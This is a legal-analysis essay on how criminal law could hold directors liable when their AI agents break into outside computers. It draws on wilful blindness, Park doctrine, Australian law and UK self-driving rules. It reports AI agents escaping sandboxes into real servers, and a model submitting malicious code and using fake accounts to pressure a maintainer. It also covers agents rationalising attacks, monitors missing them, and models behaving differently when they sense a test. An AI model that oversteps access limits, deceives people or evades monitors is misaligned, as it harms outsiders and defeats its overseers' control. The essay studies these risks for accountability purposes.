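The US Supreme Court gave a narrower definition of willful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, steps that a merely reckless person doesn't take.

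The head of a laboratory is wilfully blind if she thinks her agents are probably inside another company's network and switches off the logs so that nobody can prove it. If she leaves a monitor off because it is expensive or because she trusts the sandbox, she may be reckless or negligent, but she isn't wilfully blind. OpenAI says that it had tested its sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. No public evidence suggests that anyone kept the monitors off to avoid knowing what the agents were doing.

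Wilful blindness would do little to help a prosecutor under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It can substitute for knowledge that access is unauthorised, but not for the intention to gain access. It also concerns facts that a person could discover by looking. A director planning next week's tests knows at best how often agents break into computers. She can't discover which agent will do so next week, because it hasn't happened yet.

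### Fifty thousand runs

Suppose a director knows that one test run in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into somebody's computer, and she schedules 50,000 independent runs. She should expect five intrusions. The chance of none is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 99.3%.

| Number of runs | Expected intrusions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
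| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Knowledge of a result means practical certainty that it will happen. The director is practically certain that one of her agents will break into somebody's computer, but she can also be 99.99% sure that any particular run will be harmless. The manager in the previous section, by contrast, could be nearly certain that the next run would include a break-in, because her agents had broken in 98 times out of 100.

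There is a serious argument that the director has knowledge. If she starts all 50,000 runs with one command, that command is practically certain to cause an intrusion. A man who poisons one tablet in every 10,000 and sells 50,000 of them knows that some customers will be poisoned, and it would be no defence that he didn't know which ones.

However, a company that builds a long railway tunnel may also be practically certain that a worker will die, no matter how careful it is, and courts don't treat its directors as murderers. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this kind of awareness statistical knowledge and argues that it is usually much less blameworthy than knowing that one will harm a particular person. The tunnel builder may be as certain as the poisoner that somebody will die, but the builder is doing something useful and has tried to reduce a danger that he can't remove, while the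 poisoner created the danger on purpose and without a good reason.

Recklessness reflects that difference because it requires the risk to be unjustified. Knowledge does not require this, so if certainty about a total counted as knowledge, a court could convict a large operator without considering whether its precautions were reasonable.

It would also punish scale more than carelessness. If a careless company's agents break in once in every 100 runs and it does only 50 runs, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Its director isn't practically certain that one will happen, even though each run is 100 times as likely to cause an intrusion as a run at the larger company. The larger company could also lower each person's certainty by dividing up the work. If 50 employees each started 1,000 runs, each would have about a 9.5% chance of causing an intrusion, although the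 total risk would be unchanged. The executive who approved all 50,000 runs would still be practically certain that at least one intrusion would happen.

For these reasons, near-certainty about the total should not count as knowledge of a crime. It can count as recklessness if the director is aware of the rate and has no good reason to accept it. Suppose a cheap monitor would stop 95% of intrusions, reducing the expected number from 5 to 0.25 and the chance of at least one from 99.3% to about 22%. A director who knows this and leaves the monitor off is taking an unjustified risk. If she leaves it off because the stolen data is useful, she has started to want the intrusions, and a jury could find that she intends them.

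If she doesn't know the rate and has no reason to suspect a problem, she isn't even reckless.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which they were not at OpenAI. Agents shared their discoveries, so one success led to many. Suppose the average is still five intruding agents in 50,000 runs, but intrusions happen only in swarms of 700. The chance of a swarm is then about 0.7% (5/700). A director would have very little reason to be certain that a crime will occur, although a swarm would be far worse than a few separate intrusions. A court would need evidence about how agents influence each other before it drew conclusions from an average.

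### After the first disclosure

Real directors seldom know the rate in advance. Even 50,000 runs without an incident don't prove that the danger is negligible, since a true rate of one in 17,000 would still produce no incidents in that many runs about 5% of the time. But the first incident can greatly change a director's estimate.

Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her sandbox is sound, with one intrusion per million runs, and a 10% chance that it is leaky, with one per 10,000. On those estimates, the chance of an intrusion in her first 50,000 runs is about 14%. If one happens, she should raise the probability that the sandbox is leaky to about 69%. If she then repeats the tests without changing anything, the chance of another intrusion is about 70%. The estimates are invented for illustration, and no court would expect her to calculate them, but she could hardly claim that a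 second intrusion was a surprise.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as "unprecedented", which was reasonable at the time, but the next defendant will be much less able to rely on that description. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 attempts by two models to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. Anyone who now runs a powerful model through a hacking test with weakened safeguards should know that it might attack outsiders.

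Public incidents help prove negligence more directly than recklessness. A prosecutor can show that a reasonable person would have read about the Hugging Face break-in, but recklessness requires proof that this director was aware of the risk in her own tests. That awareness should be easy to prove against somebody who runs a safety team but harder to prove against the manager of a logistics company, who may also be taking a much smaller risk. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. If the rate fell from one in 10,000 runs to one in a million, 50,000 runs would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one intrusion.

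Official guidance and companies' own rules will also shape what courts expect. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, advised organisations to log agents' actions, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour and have a way to halt agents. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A manager who ignored such an alert would struggle to argue that she didn't understand what it meant.

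### Finding out and telling the victim

The Medicare case shows why something like a superior's duty to report would be useful for people who direct AI agents, and how much the duty would have to specify.

A duty to report intrusions would mean little unless directors also had to look for them. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the June breach when it happened, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old runs. A company that never did such a review would have had nothing to report, so a law that punished late reporting but not the failure to look would reward companies for not looking.

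The time limit should probably start when somebody at the company recognises the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the Medicare breach, which may be defensible given the billions of runs it was reviewing. It then took another 29 days to send an email, which is harder to defend. OpenAI acted much faster in the other case, notifying Hugging Face within about two days of its own first alert.

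An address for security tips is also a poor place to tell a government that your own software has entered its computers, though it suits a researcher reporting a weakness. The Australian government shares some of the blame, since the news took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI may not have broken any law by waiting. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify the people affected, but don't require the intruder to tell the organisation. Australia's main notification scheme also covers only personal information, and the government said the agent had accessed none.

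Delay after an intrusion can't make a director guilty of the intrusion itself, because she must have the required state of mind at the time of the conduct. But if she learns that agents still have access to someone's server and lets them keep using that access, she is knowingly allowing new access, and a prosecutor could argue that she intends it. That reasoning would be hard to apply to the 29 days in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew about a weakness in the portal that a criminal might also have found, but it hadn't created the weakness, and nothing suggests that its agent was still inside.

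Concealment is more dangerous for an executive than delay. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber's security and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. During the investigation, he had arranged to pay $100,000 to hackers who had stolen data about millions of users and drivers, and to have them sign agreements to keep quiet.

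If AI agents had stolen the data and no human had intended it, there would have been no felony to conceal, and the misprision charge would fail. A superior cannot be held responsible for a machine's crime for the same reason. The obstruction charge would survive, because it depends only on what the executive did to mislead the regulator. Now that several states have demanded OpenAI's records, anyone who destroyed them would be taking a serious risk, even if the agents' conduct was not a crime.

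The facts about disclosure are disputed in another incident. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki until Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, and did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the attack. If a case depended on who knew what, the dates on internal messages would probably be better evidence than anybody's memory.

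### Could Australia charge anyone?

The Australian inquiry will have to apply the federal Criminal Code, which covers conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia. The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries a maximum of two years in prison. A person commits it by intentionally causing access that they know is unauthorised.

Causation would be fairly easy to prove. The code says that a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and setting an agent to work on the task probably does. It may be less clear whether the data was restricted, because the code requires an access control system and the agent got in without a password. But the server evidently wasn't meant to release its internal files, and the definition doesn't depend on how strong the access control was.

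The difficulty is intention. Under the code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". That wording could make the argument about 50,000 runs more important in Australia than in the United States. A prosecutor could say that a director who knows her tests will almost certainly produce an intrusion therefore intends one. The defence would reply that, in the ordinary course of events, 9,999 runs out of 10,000 are harmless. The prosecutor would also need evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew the rate in June, before either incident came to light.

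A more serious offence covers unauthorised changes to data. The person must know that the change is unauthorised, but need only be reckless about whether it impairs the data or access to it. A small test file probably impaired nothing.

The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how criminal and privacy law may apply when AI gains unauthorised access. Australia's rules on corporate fault are unusually broad. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor can prove it against a company by showing that its board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence. Another way is to show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Evidence of culture could help a prosecutor if managers had dismissed repeated intrusions, but a single breach that nobody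 noticed for weeks is weak evidence of such a culture.

The rule on corporate negligence describes OpenAI's failings better. It allows a court to look at the company's conduct as a whole, and mentions inadequate supervision and inadequate systems for passing information to the people who need it. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May. But negligence isn't enough for the offence of unauthorised access, so OpenAI can't be convicted of the Medicare breach under this rule. The rule also applies only to companies, so it wouldn't make the researcher who asked about medical spending guilty of anything.

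## Experiments on whether AI agents obey, refuse or exceed instructions

Control over an organisation assumes that subordinates carry out a leader's wishes, including unstated ones. Command responsibility assumes that a superior can restrain subordinates. Prosecuting a distant leader usually depends on investigators being able to work out afterwards who did what. Researchers have tested versions of all three assumptions on AI systems, though none of them set out to answer a legal question.

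### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total. Most of them tested what happens when people let a machine do the reporting in a die-roll task that psychologists have long used to measure dishonesty. In the standard task, a participant watches a die roll and reports the number. Higher reported numbers pay more, so participants can gain a little money by lying.

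Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. Others wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". A third group gave no rules but chose the machine's training data, which came from honest or dishonest players. The last group only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
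| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About half |
| By setting a goal | 12 to 16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer, whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 80% of people would not have lied about a die roll themselves but were willing to set a goal that made a machine lie for them. These results suggest that a manager's record of personal honesty, which her lawyer may cite in court, is a poor guide to what she would let her agents do.

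The participants who chose profit didn't explicitly order cheating, but there was little doubt that they meant it, because the die had already landed and a false report was the only way to earn more. A court that accepted an implied order to shoot, as Germany's highest criminal court did in the border cases, would readily accept an implied order to misreport a die. An instruction to "beat the rival's prices" is different because a company can do that lawfully in many ways. The experiment therefore shows why a director might prefer a vague goal, but it can't show that a particular vague goal was an implied order to break the law. To prove that, a prosecutor would need evidence that the director knew no lawful methods were left.

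In further studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words, either to another person or to a language model. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Most juries would understand that as a hint to cheat.

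People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions called for full cheating, human recipients carried them out 42% of the time and the model GPT-4 93% of the time. In a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

These figures bear on fungibility, the replaceability of subordinates. If a dishonest director asked four strangers in turn to cheat at dice, and each decided independently, all four would fail to cheat with a probability of 0.58⁴, or about 11%. A single request to GPT-4 failed only 7% of the time, so GPT-4 was more dependable than the four people together. It was less dependable in the tax task, where it failed 39% of the time, while four strangers would all fail to comply about 30% of the time. Whether an AI system obeys "almost automatically" evidently depends on the task.

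Köbis and colleagues also added prohibitions to the models' instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced it but usually didn't eliminate it.

The human recipients were strangers playing for small sums, with no boss or career to worry about. Soldiers or employees might well have obeyed more often. The models were filling in numbers rather than running for hours with passwords and tools, and developers have since replaced them several times. The refusal rates are therefore out of date, and they never measured crime. The finding about people will probably stay relevant for longer, because new models don't change how comfortable people are with leaving the wrongdoing unsaid.

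### An attack on a real software project

Vague goals matter less if a director can rely on a clear prohibition. The best evidence on whether directors can do so comes from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of July 2026, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made most of the attempts against outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

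In the worst run, the model tried the permitted methods and failed. It then turned to a software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on the theory that the target network downloaded software from there. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never did, and the run ended only when the model reached its text limit. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

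XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that in some runs the instructions barred the agent from the network it needed to solve the problem. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. The testers didn't know that they had set an impossible task, and any manager could make the same mistake. But if a manager knew that nobody could meet a target lawfully, and had seen what her agents do with such targets, a jury might infer that she wanted them to use unlawful methods.

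The institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models that developers had trained to behave well. That explanation was reasonable in July 2026 but no longer is.

### Sixteen facts and one order

The institute then replayed the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the agent's summary of its own work, written just before it submitted the malicious code. The summary had misleadingly called real people "personas", so the researchers first made its wording neutral. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The agent continued for up to 50 turns, while other software simulated the outside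 world so that the agent's actions didn't reach real people.

With all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. It had enough information to recognize the problem, because when researchers asked it separately, with only about four statements added, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model continued in only three of 25 replays. This was a large drop, whereas giving the model the facts had made no visible difference. With samples this small, the true rate under the order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is very unlikely to be as high as without the order. A director who writes "that server belongs to another company" has probably done much less to prevent a break-in than one who writes "do not log into that server".

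Even an order not to break in may not stop every agent in a large hierarchy. Suppose 40 worker agents are each about to break into something, and each ignores a prohibition 12% of the time, independently of the others. On average, nearly five will break in anyway, and the chance that none will is about 0.6% (0.88⁴⁰).

A director could cite these results to argue that she lacked effective control, since ignored orders are evidence against it. But she could still stop disobedient agents if she can cut their connection to outside computers. The replays therefore weaken the defence that she prohibited the conduct far more than they support a claim that she couldn't stop it.

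The replay results may also understate the effect of an order. A director would normally put a prohibition in the agent's standing instructions or in her own message, where models may give it more weight than a line in their notes. Every replay also began when the agent was already about to attack. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers suspect "momentum", in which the agent's notes and earlier actions lead the model to infer that somebody has already approved its course. Consistent with this, XenoSpectrum reports that the model was less likely to attack if it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun. If that holds more widely, a prohibition is most useful before launch, and a director who discovers an attack in progress should stop the agents instead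 of sending them a warning.

Asking agents about their intentions is not much of a precaution either. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. But a company that vets a model by interviewing it could get excellent answers and learn little about how the model behaves during a long, difficult task.

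### How much depends on the model

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times, to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. They also read the agents' written reasoning to see why the others had not tried this.

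| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

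A director should not trust GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 equally, even though they have the same score, because one of them mostly held back when it saw no workable way to attack. It might behave worse if an attack were easier. The score for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

If the figures are taken at face value, replacing Mythos 5 with its successor, Mythos 5.1, cuts the rate of attempts by a factor of 200, while the order in the replays cut attacks by a factor of about eight. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of model may do more to prevent crimes than anything the director writes afterwards. In a company, someone in the technology department may have chosen the model long before the manager typed her goal. If that person knew how Mythos 5 had behaved and gave it unsupervised work with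 internet access and no safeguards, a prosecutor would have a better case for recklessness against that person than against the manager.

The scores may not reflect how the models would behave outside a test. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain why its newer models attack less, but the institute can't rule out that they attack less because they recognise a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that somebody might be testing its conduct, whereas the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting back were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would attack a real outsider.

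Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped the choices of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 43% of the transcripts it audited, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers almost no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, and it matters in court. A director who relied on a good test score would be acting reasonably, at least until her own agents gave her cause to doubt it, but the score would be weak evidence of how safe they were.

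All of these tests were hacking challenges with the usual safeguards turned off. An agent that compares freight tariffs under a company's ordinary settings has less reason to attack anybody, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't estimate how often it would. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how likely an agent in an office is to ignore what it has been told about a victim, though they are strong evidence that agents can do so.

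### What the logs say about the reasons

When Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer, it often claimed, on bad grounds, that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. In 90% of its answers on the subject, the model cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 such invalid arguments, and all the ones the models used supported continuing. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task.

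If a person reasoned like this, it might be compared to wilful blindness. A court can't convict the agent, but the agent's bad arguments can mislead the people who supervise it. Suppose the manager in version B of the logistics example opens the log and reads that the server her worker entered was "a test copy provided for this task". If she believes it, she doesn't know that the access was unauthorised. A jury's readiness to accept that she didn't know will depend on what else she knew. If her company had never set up a test copy of anything, she is unlikely to have believed the log for long.

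Automated monitoring has a similar weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed another of the company's incidents, because the agent's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Depending on the model, agents mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, so an alert that relied on such mentions would have missed the rest. An alert triggered by the login itself doesn't depend on how the agent describes its actions.

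### Which agent went wrong, and when?

In a hierarchy, the investigator also has to find out which agent was responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the mistake without which the task would have succeeded. This test is close to the first question lawyers ask about causation. The researchers then tried three ways of getting language models to find the same answers from the records.

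The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time. The best result for naming the right step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models then among the strongest, were not good enough for practical use. Later in 2025, Zhu and colleagues published RAFFLES, a method that repeatedly checks its own candidate answers. It found both the right agent and the right step in more than 43% of the automatically built systems in the same collection and more than 20% of the hand-built ones. Today's models probably do better, but even 43% would be of little use as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

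A prosecutor could use several tools to identify the right agent, but agreement between them is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two tools each identify the right agent out of 40 with a probability of 53.5%, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 39. If both identify the same agent, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 53.5%, because the second tool adds no information. An expert witness who presented such a result would have to show how often the tools had been wrong together.

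Poor tracing hardly matters in some prosecutions. In version A, the manager ordered the break-in, so the prosecutor doesn't have to show which worker carried it out. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign couldn't have used a confusing log as a defense either.

In version B, the manager's lawyer would cite these figures to argue that a busy manager couldn't have known about the decisive step if specialised software can't find it. The low scores are a good defence to the charge that she should have understood the cause, but a bad one to the charge that she should have noticed the break-in. Zhang and colleagues studied why tasks failed, which takes judgement about a long chain of decisions, whereas a login to a rival's server is a single event that a simple search can find. A director who sees that login knows that something is wrong, even if she doesn't know which agent first went wrong.

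Tracing is more important for choosing between defendants. If the decisive mistake was the orchestrator's order to get the prices "by any available route", an investigator would look at whoever wrote the orchestrator's standing instructions. If a worker agent misused a password it should never have had, the investigator would look at whoever set the permissions. Blaming the wrong agent can therefore lead the police to read the wrong person's messages first.

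These studies concern ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, and the programs had only the record to examine. Investigators of a serious crime would also have victims' servers, internal messages and witnesses, and they could rerun the task. OpenAI's reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face took five weeks, but the result was much better than the automated scores would suggest. A police force without OpenAI's access to the models might not match it.

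A wrong diagnosis can also affect what the director is guilty of later. Suppose the manager discovers a break-in, uses a tool to find the cause, and rewrites the instruction it identifies. The tool was wrong, and a week later another worker agent commits a similar break-in. The manager honestly believed she had fixed the problem, so the second break-in doesn't show that she accepted the risk. But that defence is weaker if she could have blocked outside logins on the first day, because the block would have worked whichever agent caused the break-in.

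## The Park case and newer statutes: responsibility that needs no guilty subordinate

Which agent went wrong matters much less if a court only has to decide who could have prevented the harm. American judges have applied such a rule to food and medicine since 1943. An executive can be guilty under it without having ordered or known about the offence, even if no subordinate had a guilty mind. Britain's law on self-driving cars instead names the responsible people and companies in advance, and a Californian law removes one defence.

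### Rats in the warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March conditions had improved, but inspectors still found contaminated food.

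Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts of exposing food to rodents. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the Baltimore letter, Acme's vice-president for legal affairs had told him the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem, and Park didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

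An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. The US Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a prosecutor makes a sufficient case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew about the violation. Executives must look for violations and correct them, but their main duty is to set up measures that prevent them.

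A defendant can reply that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that even if the president of a large company couldn't fully control daily conditions in its 874 shops, it didn't follow that he couldn't deal with basic hygiene in its 16 warehouses.

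The rule goes back to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or wrongly labelled. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that customers can't check medicines themselves, so Congress had put the risk on people who at least had the opportunity to check, including a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He declined to define which employees stand in that relation and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide sensibly.

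### Punishment without fault?

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich, objected that guilt is personal and that the court was convicting Dotterweich because of his job, since nobody had proved that he knew about the shipments or took part in them. Burger answered in Park that executives take on their authority voluntarily, and that the public can expect a high standard from people whose products affect its health. The law also doesn't demand the impossible, since a defendant who was powerless to prevent the violation is not guilty.

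Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in Park, read the majority's standard as negligence and agreed with it, but he objected that the trial judge hadn't explained it to the jury. The judge had told the jurors to convict if Park had a "responsible relation to the situation", which in Stewart's view amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

Park probably was negligent, so the verdict seems fair. He knew from the 1970 letter that his system had failed in Philadelphia, and by the time of the violation charged in the fifth count he had also received a letter about the Baltimore warehouse. But prosecutors used the 1970 letter only to answer his claim that he had reasonably relied on his staff. Under Burger's rule they could have made their case without it, so the rule would also allow convictions that seem unfair.

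Low penalties make the rule easier to defend. The maximum for a first offence was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, but judges do sometimes impose prison. In United States v. DeCoster (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for the owner of an egg company and his son, after the company's eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Both men said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority wrote that the rule requires negligence, and found that the evidence showed the men had been negligent.

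### A better fit in form than in substance

The rule in Park doesn't require a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it avoids the difficulty that command responsibility has with AI agents. Park's offence was a state of affairs, food exposed to rodents, and it didn't matter whether a lazy employee or a badly fitting door had let them in. The prosecution didn't have to show that anyone in the warehouse had a guilty mind. A legislature could likewise make it an offence for a company's AI agents to enter a computer without permission, and courts would then ask who had the authority to prevent it.

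That question also suits hierarchies in which nobody reviews most of what the agents do. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. They count oversight as meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. A court could sensibly use this test to decide whether a director was powerless, provided it also looked at the weeks before launch.

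However, Park's rule is poorly suited to serious crimes. Burger applied it to a statute that doesn't require awareness of wrongdoing. The rule determines who is liable for such an offence, but it can't remove the mental element from an offence that has one, such as unauthorised access in both Britain and the United States.

Courts are also reluctant to assume that a legislature has dropped the mental element from an old and serious crime. In Morissette v. United States (1952), a man had taken used bomb casings from an air force range, believing that the air force had abandoned them. The statute on taking government property didn't mention criminal intent, but the Supreme Court required it because theft always had. Breaking into a rival's computer is much closer to theft than to the warehouse violations in Park.

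Park's conviction was also a fairly accurate description of his failure, but convicting a manager of computer intrusion for merely failing to prevent it would make the manager look like a hacker.

### The manager who had no warning

In version C of the logistics example, a worker agent logged into the rival's server, though the manager had set a lawful goal and had no warning. She isn't guilty under existing hacking laws. But suppose a legislature made it a minor offence, punishable only by a fine, to have authority over AI agents and fail to prevent them from entering a computer without permission.

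If she could have restricted the agents' logins, she would be guilty under Park's rule, even if the danger had never occurred to her. If the IT department alone could change the permissions, she could plead that she was powerless, and the head of IT would be the more likely defendant. The chief executive might be guilty too. He can't read the logs of 40 agents, just as Park couldn't inspect 874 shops, but he can make sure the company blocks unapproved outside logins.

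The manager's power to prevent the login should be judged by what she could have done while still running the business. A prosecutor might argue that she could have done without agents, but Park could also have closed his warehouses, and if that counted as power, no defendant could ever be powerless. If her company had installed a sound block and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI says its agents did in 2026, she should be acquitted.

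The rule is hardest to justify in Version C, because that version is like Park's case without the 1970 letter. Version B, in which the logs had already recorded similar conduct, is much closer to what happened at Acme.

The rule would also be hard on careful people who run many agents. The director in the earlier example had a monitor that stops 95% of intrusions, but over 50,000 test runs she still had about a 22% chance of at least one getting past it. Under a strict offence, that would also be her chance of committing a crime, however good her precautions were.

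Legislatures often deal with this by allowing a defence for anyone who proves that she took all reasonable care. The result is close to the separate offence of failing to supervise, except that the defendant bears the burden of proof. Suppose the logs are missing and nobody can tell whether the manager had set a sensible block. The court will convict her if she has to prove that she was careful, but acquit her if the prosecutor has to prove that she was careless. Requiring defendants to prove care gives directors a strong reason to keep records, but it also means convicting some who were careful and disorganised. That may be tolerable if the penalty is a fine, but not if it is several years in prison.

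### Who answers for a self-driving car

A jury in a case like Park's has to decide afterwards who was responsible. The UK Parliament tried to settle much of that question before any car drives itself, by passing the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

Under the act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in a self-driving car and could take over but isn't driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She does have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

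Her immunity has limits. If the car signals that she must take over, she becomes responsible again once the time for doing so runs out, unless the car then fails to meet the requirement to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. She can still be guilty of using a car in a dangerous state if a careful user would have noticed the danger when switching on the self-driving feature.

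Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which in practice will usually be a company. It has a general duty to ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The government must record the entity's name in a public register. If the car breaks traffic rules, the government can suspend the authorisation or order the entity to make changes. If nobody in the car is able to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

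Parliament reserved most of the criminal penalties for people who mislead the government about safety. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The government may also require the company to nominate a consenting individual to answer for the information. Putting a driverless vehicle on the road outside this system is also an offence.

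| Who can be guilty | When | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The nominated individual | The company gave false safety information or withheld it, and she can't prove that she took all reasonable precautions | 5 years |
| A senior manager | The company committed that offence, and he consented to it or connived in it | 5 years |
| Anybody | He or she destroyed or altered safety information to keep the truth from the government | 5 years |
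| A person who uses a driverless vehicle without an authorised feature or a licensed operator | He or she knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that this was so | 2 years, or life if the vehicle kills somebody |

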